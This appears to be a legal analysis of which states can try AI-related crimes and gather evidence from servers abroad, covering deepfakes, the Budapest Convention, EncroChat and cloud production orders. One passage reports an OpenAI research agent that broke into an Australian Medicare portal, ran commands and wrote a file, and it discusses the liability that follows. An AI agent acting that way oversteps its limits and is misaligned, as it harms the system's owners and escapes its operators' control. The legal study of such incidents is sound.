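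After 60 days, the German backups are the company's only copies of the picture, and the last expires about four months after the request. If the company kept backups for only two weeks, they would already be gone. The flag in Virginia could then show that a classifier had marked the account as possibly making sexual content, but not whose face was in the picture.

Other storage policies would change the table. If the company kept flagged chats for two years, as Anthropic may, the request and the picture would still be available in full. If it stored content where inference took place, as AWS does for some models, both would be kept in Norway for up to 30 days. The user may also have saved the picture on a phone in Toronto, where Canadian police could look for it without the company's help.

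## When the location of a server makes a crime triable there

Even if nothing useful remained in the Norwegian data centre, Norway might still claim the right to try the user because the computers that made the picture were on its soil. That claim assumes that a server's location is enough to make a crime triable there. A defence lawyer in Toronto might argue that only Norway can hold the trial, which assumes that a country can try the crime only if the server is there. Courts have fairly firmly rejected the second assumption but have been less consistent about the first. Most of their decisions concern servers that stored or forwarded data, whereas the Norwegian computers created something new.

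### The place of the crime in treaties and codes

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the main treaty on computer crime. Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the treaty's offences when someone commits them "in its territory". The duty also covers offences on the party's ships and aircraft, and offences by its nationals "if the offence is punishable under criminal law where it was committed" or if no state has territorial jurisdiction. A party may opt out of the rules on ships, aircraft and nationals, but not the rule on territory. Its own law may also include wider grounds for jurisdiction. If several parties claim jurisdiction over the same offence, they must consult "where appropriate" about which of them should prosecute.

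The article does not mention servers. The treaty's explanatory report gives one example that involves a computer's location. In that example, an attack on a computer in a party's territory counts as territorial even if the attacker is elsewhere. The example covers a computer that is the target of an attack, but not one that an offender merely uses to attack something else or to make a picture.

Three EU directives are more specific about online crime.

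| Directive | Offences | When a member state must have jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2011/93, Article 17 | Sexual abuse of children, including images | The offence happens "in whole or in part" on its territory, or the offender is a national. Online offences count if the offender used the technology from its territory, wherever the technology is based |
| 2013/40, Article 12 | Attacks on computer systems | The offender is physically on its territory, wherever the target is, or the target is on its territory, wherever the offender is. Jurisdiction over nationals may depend on the act being a crime where it happened |
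| 2024/1385, Article 12 | Violence against women, including the sharing of sexual deepfakes | Much the same as under the 2011 directive |

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive in February 2024, partly to cover images made with AI. Member states have until June 2027 to bring the 2024 directive into national law.

Under these rules, a user who typed the request in Lyon could be tried in France even if the data centre was in Norway. The directives are much less clear on whether the data centre's location alone would be enough for a trial there. Norway is not an EU member, but the same question arises for data centres in Ireland or Germany. A prosecutor could argue that inference is a "part" of the offence, and the three texts neither confirm nor exclude that reading.

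France has gone further. Since 2016, Article 113-2-1 of its Penal Code has treated any serious or mid-level offence committed through an electronic network as committed in France if the victim lives there or is an organisation with its seat there. The offender, the server and the audience can all be abroad. Jurisdiction under this rule depends on where the victim lives, not on nationality, so a Brazilian living in Lyon has the same protection as a French citizen living there. Because the code treats the offence as committed in France, prosecutors don't have to meet the extra conditions that French law attaches to mid-level offences against French citizens abroad.

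### Why a foreign server does not prevent a trial

The leading English case is R v Sheppard and Whittle. Stephen Whittle wrote racially inflammatory articles and emailed them to Simon Sheppard, who edited them and uploaded them to a server in Torrance, California. Both men did this in England, according to SCL's *The Internet and Criminal Jurisdiction* (2010), an article from a British society for technology lawyers. They appealed their convictions under the Public Order Act 1986, arguing that only the courts where the server was located could try the case.

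The Court of Appeal rejected this in January 2010. It asked whether a "substantial measure" of the activities had taken place in England, a test that LCCSA's *R v Simon Guy Sheppard : R v Stephen Whittle* (2010) traces to a 2004 judgment. The two men had written, edited, uploaded and controlled the material in the UK, and aimed it mainly at the British public. 5RB's *R v Sheppard & Whittle*, a summary by a London barristers' chambers, describes the Californian server as "merely one stage in the transmission of the material". The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone in England had read the articles; it was enough that the public could access them.

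According to SCL's *Internet Publication* (2010), both sides accepted that the material was lawful in California. If the server's location had been decisive, the men could have avoided trial by renting server space in a country with more permissive laws. This is probably the best practical reason not to require that the server be in the country where the trial is held. The legal site Slaw, in *UK Web Jurisdiction Case Over Hate Literature* (2010), compared the ruling with Citron v Zundel, a Canadian human rights case that also concerned material on a Californian server and had the same outcome.

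Sheppard was an easy case in one respect, because almost everything except the server was English. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a harder one, in which a man in the Czech Republic had uploaded swastikas to YouTube, where Germans could watch the videos. The court held that he had acted where he was physically present when he uploaded them, so German law did not apply. On that reasoning, the user in the invented case acted in Toronto. The German parliament later extended the law to some uploads from abroad.

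Canadian law also seems to support a trial in Toronto. In Libman v The Queen (1985), salespeople in Toronto telephoned people in the United States and persuaded them to send money to Central America for worthless mining shares. The Supreme Court of Canada nonetheless allowed a Canadian trial, because a significant portion of the activities had taken place in Canada and the offence had a "real and substantial link" with the country. If a person types at a keyboard in Toronto and receives the result there, the offence would seem to meet this test wherever the computing takes place.

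### When a server's location is enough

American courts have had to decide more often whether a server's location is enough to hold a trial there, because the US Constitution requires a federal criminal trial in the state and district where the crime happened. These venue rules divide cases among American districts. They do not determine whether the United States or Norway may try someone, but they require courts to decide where an online crime took place.

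In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners through a flaw in AT&T's website. Auernheimer was in Arkansas, Spitler was in California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. Prosecutors tried Auernheimer in New Jersey, partly because about 4,500 of the iPad owners lived there. A jury convicted him, but in 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in United States v Auernheimer because New Jersey was the wrong venue.

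The appeals court looked at the acts that the hacking statute prohibits, which were accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Nobody had done either in New Jersey. On this reasoning, the case could probably have been tried in Texas or Georgia, where the computers that the two men accessed were located. The court did not count the victims' homes, whereas the French rule does.

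In SEC v Straub, a civil case, the court gave far more weight to servers. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued three executives of the Hungarian company Magyar Telekom over alleged bribes to officials in Macedonia. The executives had sent their emails from outside the United States, but some passed through or ended up on American servers. The anti-bribery law applies only to someone who uses a means of interstate commerce to further the bribe. The executives argued that they had not known their emails would enter the country. In 2013 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case. In his view, the statute required corrupt intent about the bribe, but not knowledge of the emails' route.

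A Norwegian prosecutor could use that reasoning to argue that the user in Toronto did not need to know where the inference ran. But the ruling came at an early stage of a case that later settled, and the servers met only one requirement of the statute. Magyar Telekom's securities also traded in New York, so the executives had a link with the United States regardless of how an email was routed.

#### Venue through a server that investigators chose

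US federal law lets prosecutors bring a "continuing" offence in any district where the defendant began, continued or completed it. In *Unconstitutional Cyberpunks*, a 2026 article in the University of Colorado Law Review, Hagan argues that if someone in one state sends a stolen password through a server in a second to a buyer in a third, prosecutors could choose any of the three. One court allowed a defendant from Florida to be tried in New Jersey, where an accomplice had sent him to speak to a car salesman and a payment had happened to pass through a Federal Reserve computer.

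Prosecutors still have to prove the route when it forms part of the offence. In United States v Golightley, a man in Kansas threatened to take down the website of a Kansas company. He sent the threat through a form on the company's website, which ran on servers in Kansas. The section he was charged under applied only if the threat crossed state lines, and prosecutors had assumed that he sent it by email through servers outside Kansas. An appeals court vacated the conviction in 2020. A prosecutor whose case depended on an AI model having run in Norway would face a similar burden and would probably need the provider's routing log to meet it.

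In Hagan's "hosted-server scenario", investigators choose the route of their own internet traffic. Agents in Florida pose online as buyers of stolen government passwords, and they connect through a server in Colorado because they want to work with a keen prosecutor there. A contractor in Ohio sells them a password to an Air Force network, while his masking software happens to send his traffic through Texas. Hagan concludes that current law would allow a trial in Colorado because the password was transferred on the server there, even though neither the agents nor the contractor is in the state.

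No reported case matches these facts exactly. Hagan imagined them, drawing on conversations during an internship at the US Attorney's Office in Colorado, so they illustrate what the law may permit rather than a known practice. The closest precedents are decisions that let agents choose where a drug sale happens. In one, the Ninth Circuit upheld venue in northern California because an informant there had phoned the defendant, who had never been to the district.

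Hagan thinks that only Ohio and Texas should be able to try the contractor: Ohio because he was there, and Texas because his data passed through it before the government interfered. The argument for Texas is hard to accept because the contractor's software changed servers about every minute, so the link to Texas was as accidental as the link to Norway in the invented case. Hagan also recommends that courts try defendants in cybercrime conspiracies only where they could have foreseen a link to the place of trial. If courts applied that test to every online crime, Texas would probably fail it.

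### Making an illegal image

The verbs a law uses to define an offense matter for AI crimes too. For a sexual deepfake, the main choice is between laws that punish making the picture and laws that punish showing it to others.

France's deepfake offence applies to someone who shares a deepfake with the public or another person. The 2024 EU directive similarly requires member states to punish people who create such pictures and then make them publicly accessible. Under these laws, generating the picture is only preparation, so where the user posts or sends it and where others see it matter much more than where the model runs.

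If the statute punishes making the picture, inference is more plausibly the criminal act, but it is still uncertain who "makes" the picture and where. A court could treat the chatbot as the user's tool and hold that the user made the picture in Toronto, just as someone who prints over a network might be held to act at the keyboard. Or it could hold that the picture was made in Norway, where it first existed.

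Legislators can avoid the problem by punishing the request itself. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and a separate offence of requesting one. The second offence is complete once the user makes the request, so a prosecutor relying on it doesn't need to find out which data centre processed it, or whether any did.

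### Advice before a violent crime

When a chatbot advises someone who then commits violence, the state where the victim is harmed usually has a strong territorial claim to jurisdiction. Florida is testing whether that claim extends to the company that made the chatbot. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors had reviewed chats between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom his office identifies as the gunman, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

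The legal theory is complicity. Under Florida law, someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that another person then commits or attempts is as responsible as that person. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. OpenAI has denied responsibility, and a spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged the crime. Uthmeier announced an investigation but no charges.

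The location of its servers gives OpenAI little protection here. Florida's complicity statute applies whether or not the helper was present at the crime, and its jurisdiction rule covers an offence if a result that forms part of it, such as a death, occurs in the state. It should therefore make no difference whether the answers came from computers in Texas or Norway. The prosecutors' subpoena for documents reflects this. They requested policies and training materials on users' threats of harm and on cooperation with police, along with lists of managers and staff, but not information about where the model ran.

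Those documents bear on fault, the more difficult part of the case. A chatbot is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to connect its answers to something that people at OpenAI knew, intended or neglected. That conduct probably took place in the company's offices, where staff wrote the rules and decided how to respond to warnings. A state that based its jurisdiction only on the company's own conduct would therefore treat California, not the data centre, as the relevant location.

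### An agent that breaks into a computer

When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the location of that computer is a clear place to locate the crime. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention gives this as an example of a basis for jurisdiction, and the 2013 EU directive requires jurisdiction on the same basis. But at least two other places may matter: the office of the people who set the agent to work and the data centre where the model ran. An incident in June 2026 involved all three places.

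OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without a password, it got the server to run instructions it sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

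OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later and took another 30 days to report it (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It found the breach while reviewing past agent runs, so Australia learned of it only because OpenAI still had records of what its agents had done. OpenAI sent its report on 10 September to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

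Australia's Criminal Code gives its computer offences "extended geographical jurisdiction". Under section 15.1, they apply if the conduct takes place wholly or partly in Australia. They also apply to conduct wholly abroad if a result that forms part of the offence occurs in Australia, or if the offender is an Australian citizen or company. Under section 16.2, a person who sends an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia acts partly in Australia. If the portal's server was in Australia, each command that the agent sent to it should therefore count as conduct partly in Australia, wherever OpenAI ran the model.

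The United States could also claim jurisdiction, because OpenAI is an American company and the federal hacking statute protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. Neither country would need to rely on where the inference took place.

Whether anyone committed an offence is less certain. The likely charge is unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires that the accused intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent cannot legally hold an intention, so a prosecutor would have to attribute one to the company, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued in the same article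 that Australia should prosecute OpenAI because the company could easily have prevented the breach by keeping the agent off the internet. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's care, but carelessness is not enough to establish an offence that requires intention.

Albanese said in September that the government would take urgent advice on whether an offence had occurred and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised within days and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. No police referral had become public by early December.

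The government is instead considering a new offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposal to punish a company if a model it develops causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The proposal came from a review that the government ordered after the breach. The full report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), also found that OpenAI had reported the breach too late and inadequately.

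A "failure to prevent" offence would make intention less of a problem, but it would be harder to say where the offence took place. A company's failure to take precautions arguably happens where it should have taken them, which for OpenAI would be San Francisco. Australia could still rely on the break-in as a result within its territory, but only if legislators make the harm an element of the offence or expressly cover harm that starts abroad.

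### The Council of Europe's work on AI crime

A treaty could settle some of these questions, and the Council of Europe has considered one. It asked its committee on crime problems to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability by the end of 2025. *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) provided background for the committee's work.

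Their paper is mostly about who should be liable. They reject criminal punishment of AI systems, which cannot understand it. They also reject unpredictability as an excuse, and compare a company that offers this excuse to a zoo director who releases a tiger and then says that tigers are wild. In their view, the unpredictability itself creates a duty of care. But they consider automatic liability for everyone involved disproportionate, and suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who fall short of current technical standards or take no reasonable measures to control the risks.

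One proposal is to write the law around "criminal activities within the lifecycle of AI systems", including careless design and training as well as harmful use. If careless training is a crime, the country where a company trained its model may be able to claim territorial jurisdiction years before anyone misuses the model. Criminalizing conduct at more stages of an AI system's life could also let more countries claim that part of a crime happened on their soil.

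In 2025 a Council of Europe committee asked governments what a new treaty should contain, listing jurisdiction, extradition, legal assistance and digital evidence among the options. The *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains answers from 24 states. Belgium replied that any new treaty should cover every option listed, though it doubted that a treaty was strictly necessary. It knew of no Belgian judgment or criminal investigation concerning an offence committed by AI. A treaty that covered jurisdiction would still have to define the place of the crime, which Article 22 of the Budapest Convention, the obvious model, leaves to national law.

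### Whether the place of inference should count

No published court decision appears to have turned on where inference ran. The arguments therefore rest on comparisons with older kinds of crime.

One argument for placing the crime at the data centre is that the computers in Norway produced the picture. The server in Sheppard, by contrast, only received articles that two men in England had already written. In many legal systems, a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is responsible for what the helper does, and the crime can take place where the helper acts. By analogy, the data centre is the helper. Norway also has an interest in not becoming a convenient place to produce illegal material for the rest of the world. If the user's own country has no law against making such pictures, Norway may be the only state able to act.

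The opposing argument is that the location of inference is a matter of chance, because it depends on how busy the provider's machines were. If running inference in a country were enough to give its courts jurisdiction, two people who typed the same request in the same street could face the laws of different countries, and neither could have known which. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez stress that AI offences must respect Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convictions for acts that were not crimes at the time. The European Court of Human Rights has long interpreted that article to require that people be able to foresee what is criminal. It is difficult to see how users could foresee which country's law would apply if that depended on where a load balancer sent their requests.

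A rule based on where inference happens could also be difficult to apply when a provider splits one answer between machines in two countries. The rule could make both countries places of the crime, or require a court to decide which stage of the computation mattered.

For an ordinary chatbot user, the argument that the server's location is accidental seems stronger. The comparison with an unwitting helper works best when the offender has chosen the helper and sent them somewhere, and this user did neither. The comparison is much more persuasive when someone chooses the location on purpose. Suppose a criminal group deliberately rents GPUs in Norway to run an image model without safeguards, and sells its pictures worldwide. Norway would then have a good claim to try the group's members, even if they never visit the country, because the data centre would be more like a workshop than a relay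 on the network.

### Which states could try the user

The invented case does not specify whether the user showed the picture to anyone. This matters more than the location of any server, because many laws on sexual deepfakes of adults punish sharing them but not making them.

Canada has the strongest territorial claim but may lack a suitable offence. Section 162.1 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, but not to make one and keep it. The section dates from before deepfakes were common, and in December 2025 the Canadian government introduced a bill to extend it to them. France has a weaker territorial claim, but the victim lives there and its offence expressly covers AI-made pictures. Once the user shows the picture to someone else online, Article 113-2-1 should bring the case within French jurisdiction, even if nobody in France has seen it.

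| State | If the user keeps the picture private | If the user shares it online |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The user acted there, but the offence of sharing does not apply | Yes, if the offence covers fake images |
| France | Probably not, because its offence requires showing the picture to someone | Yes, because the victim lives there |
| United States | No clear claim over the user | Possibly, if the user posted it through an American service |
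| Norway | Only if its law punishes making such a picture and counts inference as part of the act | Weak, because the sharing happened elsewhere |
| Ireland | Storage alone gives no clear claim | The same |
| Germany | Storage of a backup gives no clear claim | The same |

A case against the provider would rest on different jurisdictional links, as in the French inquiry into Grok, and would require an offence by the company itself.

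The answers would also change if the person in the picture were a child. Most states punish making sexual images of children even if the maker never shows them to anyone, and Canadian law covers fictional images too. Canada could then try the user for making the picture, and Norway could at least argue that the picture was partly made in its data centre. Canada would still be the natural place for the trial, since the user lives there and Norway would first have to ask for extradition.

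## Seizing servers on home soil and searching data held abroad

A state that can try the user still needs evidence, and its police may be able to collect some of it without foreign help. They can seize a machine in their own country or use a computer there to access data stored abroad. Nobody seriously disputes the power to seize, but seizing a machine may yield very little evidence from an AI service. A remote search can yield much more, although states and scholars disagree about when it is lawful.

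### Seizing a machine

Police usually need a warrant to search a data centre. *HR-2019-610-A* (2019), a Supreme Court of Norway decision about the music-streaming company Tidal, sets out the rules in Norway, where the invented request ran. Police may search the premises of a company that is not a suspect if they have just cause to suspect an offence punishable by imprisonment, and special grounds to expect evidence there. The search must also be proportionate. The first requirement could end a Norwegian inquiry early, because the user may not have committed a crime under Norwegian law.

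If an AI provider rents its servers, the police would probably serve the warrant on the cloud host, which controls the building. The host can point out the right rack but may be unable to read the disks. Police may instead search a company's office, where staff may be able to log in to its systems. French police, for example, searched X's Paris office in February 2026.

Investigators can remove the server or make a forensic image, an exact copy of everything on its disks. They also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so a court can later check the copy. Imaging lets the host keep the server running for other customers. A screenshot is weaker evidence. Peče and Šepec (2024), in *The dilemma of the location of digital evidence*, compare it to photographing a document during a house search instead of seizing it.

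If the disks are encrypted, the police also need the key. Norwegian law lets them order anyone who deals with a computer system to provide the information needed to access it, but the order helps only if someone within their reach has that information. Suspects may have to give up passwords too. In May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights held in Minteh v France that forcing a suspect to reveal a phone password did not violate the right against self-incrimination, according to Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026).

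Sometimes a company cannot hand over a decryption key because it does not have one. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot open their iCloud content even under a lawful order. OpenAI's option with customer-held keys has the same effect on stored chats, but a provider's computers normally have to read a request to answer it.

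### What an inference server would yield

The police would first have to find the right machine quickly, among perhaps thousands. In the Tidal case, investigators applied for a warrant on 3 December 2018, received it two days later and began the search on 17 December. At that pace, the request to the AI would have disappeared from the accelerator's memory and any cache long before the police arrived.

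Encryption could defeat a faster search. A server often fetches its disk key at startup from a separate key service, which may be in another country, and keeps the key in memory while it runs. If officers unplug the server to seize it, they lose the key and everything else in memory. They could try to copy the memory while the server is running, but this usually requires administrator access and would not defeat confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory.

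One accelerator can process requests from many users at once, so a copy of its memory could also contain pieces of other users' chats from several countries. A judge would have to weigh that intrusion against the small chance of finding one user's request.

Seizing one copy also leaves the others in place. If Irish police took a disk containing the chat history, the provider could keep running the service from a replica, and the backup would still be in Germany. Peče and Šepec point out that investigators may not know how many duplicates exist or which one they are viewing. Seizure is therefore a poor way to remove an illegal picture from circulation. One copy is enough for evidence, though, and the provider's cleanup program cannot erase a copy that the police hold.

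### EncroChat and the server in Roubaix

Police have gained far more from a server when a whole communications network depended on it. EncroChat sold phones that exchanged encrypted messages through servers at a data centre run by the French company OVH in Roubaix, northern France, according to Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat could lead to new*. French investigators found that suspects, mainly in drug cases, were using the phones. Ordinary interception could not produce readable messages, but the French police could reach the servers.

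According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Affaire C-670/22* (2024), French police copied data from the server in 2018 and 2019 with a judge's permission. A joint investigation team that included Dutch experts used the data to develop a Trojan, malicious software disguised as something harmless. In spring 2020, a court in Lille allowed the team to install it on the server, which sent it to the phones as a fake update. The Trojan affected 32,477 of the 66,134 registered users, across 122 countries, including about 4,600 in Germany.

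French and Dutch officials had told other states about the plan at a video conference that March. From 3 April to 28 June, German federal police consulted the data on phones in Germany, which arrived daily on a Europol server. On 2 June, Frankfurt prosecutors asked for permission to use the data in court by issuing a European Investigation Order, a formal request from one EU state's judicial authorities to another's. The Lille court agreed. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) put the results at more than 6,500 arrests and 3,800 legal proceedings in the EU.

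German police could not have entered the Roubaix data centre. They would also have struggled to get permission for a similar operation in Germany, because German law requires concrete suspicion of a listed offence. The server's location therefore determined which country's hacking rules governed the collection of evidence for German trials. But many of the phones were outside France, so French police were also taking data from devices in other countries.

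#### The EU court's ruling

The Regional Court in Berlin doubted that it could use this evidence against a defendant known as M.N., and referred the issue to the EU court. In April 2024 the EU court ruled that a prosecutor may request evidence that another member state already holds, if a prosecutor could order the same kind of transfer in a domestic case. The requesting authority cannot review whether the other state collected the evidence properly. In principle, it made no difference that France had taken the data from phones in Germany, partly for Germany's benefit.

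The court also held that hacking the phones counted as intercepting telecommunications, so France had to notify the member states where the users were. A notified state has 96 hours to object if its own law would not allow the interception in a similar case. The court held that the notification requirement protects users as well as state sovereignty. A criminal court must exclude evidence that the defendant cannot comment on effectively and that is likely to have a dominant influence on the findings of fact.

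That last rule matters because France had classified the hacking method as a defence secret, which prevented outside experts from checking the data. *EncroChat – A Judicial Chronology* (Lannier, 2026) reports that France's Constitutional Council accepted this secrecy in 2022, citing safeguards such as sealed data and a certificate that the results were genuine. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, later said that the certificate rule did not apply because investigators had captured the messages in readable form and never had to decrypt them.

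#### Later disputes over admissibility

National courts have reached different results. The Berlin court excluded EncroChat evidence in December 2024, as Computer Weekly reported in *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. But in *5 StR 687/24* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set aside a Hamburg acquittal and held that such data could be used. In *2 BvR 625/25*, Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) similarly accepted that courts need not exclude evidence from ANOM, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran, even assuming that Germany had not been notified.

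Other courts have considered Sky ECC, another encrypted phone service with servers in Roubaix. *Österreich* (2026), from heise online, reports that in October 2026 Austria's Constitutional Court allowed foreign evidence of this kind even though the French method would have been illegal in Austria. According to a defence lawyer's account in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), Austrian courts may still have to exclude the chats if collecting them interfered disproportionately with fundamental rights.

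The same month, a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC chats in a case because the defendants could not challenge, in either Italy or France, how France had collected and transferred them, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026). This is a serious gap, since the trial court must trust the state that collected the evidence, and that state's courts may refuse to hear someone on trial elsewhere. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by two EncroChat defendants in Britain because they had not first used remedies in France. Lannier doubts that French courts would have heard them.

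Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the EU court, argued that France should let people prosecuted abroad challenge the interception in French courts, but did not think the lack of a remedy should automatically exclude the evidence, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026). The court had not ruled by 5 December 2026.

#### Why a chatbot is different

The legal case for hacking EncroChat depended heavily on assumptions about its users. German federal police treated use of the service as grounds to suspect serious crime. The Court of Cassation found the operation sufficiently targeted because it covered only EncroChat users, even though it covered all of them. Neither argument would work for a chatbot that millions of people use for homework and emails.

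AI servers also differ technically from EncroChat's. EncroChat's server could send updates to every phone, but a server that runs inference normally cannot install software on a user's device. A chatbot provider also spreads requests across many sites, so police who intercepted traffic in Norway would get only the requests the load balancer sent there. They would have less reason to intercept traffic anyway, because the provider often keeps readable chats and can produce them under a court order. A criminal group that runs its own image model on a rented server would be much more like EncroChat.

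### Opening foreign data through a login

Police can often reach data abroad without malware. If a suspect's phone is unlocked and logged in to an app, an officer may only have to open the app. Investigators can also log in with a password they obtained lawfully.

In the Tidal case, Norwegian investigators suspected that an unknown person had manipulated play counts to influence royalty payments. At Tidal's Oslo office, the company's technical director helped them download source code from an Amazon server in the United States to a USB stick. They also wanted his Google emails, which were stored in the Netherlands, Finland, Belgium or Iceland. Tidal objected that Norway had no power to search servers in other countries.

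The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the search. It stressed that police were acting in Norway against a Norwegian company, under a Norwegian court's warrant and with access details the company had supplied. Tidal could retrieve the data at any time, and copying it would leave the originals unchanged.

Sweden's law goes further. In *Ö 5686-22* (2023), the Swedish Supreme Court allowed a remote search of a suspect's documents even though the prosecutor did not know which cloud service held them or which country they were in. Police had already seized phones and computers from the man, who was suspected of money laundering and accounting offences. For such a search, the offence must fall within Swedish jurisdiction, and the police must use equipment in Sweden and leave the content unchanged. They may enter an account only by logging in as its user would, so they may not install software to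 get around a password, and they may not use the search for continuous surveillance. The suspect may live abroad, and the storage company may be foreign.

#### Article 32 and data in an unknown place

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention allows two kinds of cross-border access without the other state's permission. Police may access publicly available data wherever it is stored. They may also use a computer in their own country to access data stored in another treaty country if they have the lawful and voluntary consent of someone legally authorized to disclose it. A user in Toronto who willingly opens a chat for police might give valid consent, but a user whose phone police unlock by force has not consented.

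The consent rule also depends on police knowing that the data is in a country that has joined the treaty. With cloud storage they often don't, a problem known as "loss of location". They cannot ask a state for help if they don't know which state has the data. The Swedish court considered this a strong practical reason to allow remote searches. It also noted that the treaty's drafters could not agree on situations beyond those covered by Article 32, and that the article does not forbid access in those cases.

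#### Whether the search breaches another state's sovereignty

The disagreement is about where the search takes place. Peče and Šepec locate digital evidence where the storage device is. In their view, an officer who enters a foreign system without permission acts inside the other state, even when working from an office at home. Tidal made a similar argument and warned that if Norway could search servers abroad this way, it would have to accept other states searching servers in Norway.

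The Norwegian court replied that many states already accepted such searches and that it knew of no protests from the states where the data was stored. In 2012, Denmark's Supreme Court had allowed police to open a defendant's Facebook and Messenger accounts with codes obtained by wiretap. An EU working group reported in 2018 that at least 20 member states allowed police, with judicial approval, to search a device and remote data accessible from it. But some countries forbid such searches, and until 2023 the dominant view in Sweden was that police could not make them.

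The Swedish court looked for a rule of international law forbidding the search and found none. This approach can be challenged because, under the Lotus judgment, a state may not enforce its law on foreign territory unless a rule permits it. The court's conclusion therefore depends on treating the search as taking place mainly in Sweden. That is easier to accept when the account holder is in the country and could download the same data than when police use a password to enter the account of someone who lives abroad.

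Shurson would also consider how much interest the other state has in the data. A country has little at stake if it merely stores messages between two people elsewhere, but it may have good reason to object if the data of one of its citizens is involved. This seems a better test than where the data is stored, although police who do not know the location may be unable to apply it in advance.

### Norway's machine and the user's phone

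In the invented case, Norwegian police could seize the right server and still find no readable chat data on it. The Tidal ruling might help them if the provider had an office in Norway whose staff could open the chat history stored in Ireland. A cloud host's technicians probably wouldn't have that access.

Canadian police would do better to search the user's phone or computer in Toronto. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an offence had occurred, which could be a problem if the user made the picture but never shared it. Section 487 of Canada's Criminal Code lets police who search a computer in a building also search data "available to" it, but does not mention servers abroad. Minteh does not bind Canadian courts, which have generally been reluctant to force suspects to reveal passwords.

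If police in Toronto opened the logged-in app on the first day, they could copy the chat stored in Ireland. Ireland might object, but its interest would be fairly weak if storage was its only link to the case. After the user deleted the chat on the second day, it would no longer appear in the app, and police could find the picture themselves only if it was saved on the device. The user's login would not give them access to the backup in Germany or the safety flag in Virginia, so they would need the provider to produce both.

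## Ordering a company to hand over data it controls in another country

If a court has power over the company, it can issue a production order requiring the company to retrieve the backup from the German data centre and hand it over. The court can punish a refusal. Police do not have to enter the data centre, as they would with a search warrant, which normally has no force across a border. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), an article by a Canadian lawyer who represents companies facing police demands, explains that a production order generally works wherever the record is, as long as the court has jurisdiction over whoever controls it.

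American courts ordered companies to hand over paper records held abroad long before cloud storage. In 1983 a federal appeals court in New York held that Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities company, had to give a grand jury records it kept in Switzerland, because it controlled them. This rule was harder to apply to emails because the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that governs when service providers must disclose them, calls the demand a "warrant". That word suggests the search of a place, so companies could argue that the place had to be in the United States.

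### The Microsoft warrant and the Google rulings

In 2013 federal agents obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for a Microsoft customer's emails because they believed the account was being used for drug trafficking. Microsoft found that it stored the contents of the emails entirely in Dublin and asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them. The court refused and held the company in contempt, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

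The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 2016. Judge Susan Carney wrote that even messages in the cloud have "a discernible physical location", which for these emails was Ireland. The court held that Congress had not made the Act apply abroad, so Microsoft did not have to produce them. Yet Microsoft's staff in Redmond, Washington, could have opened the emails from their desks, as Judge Gerard Lynch noted in a separate opinion.

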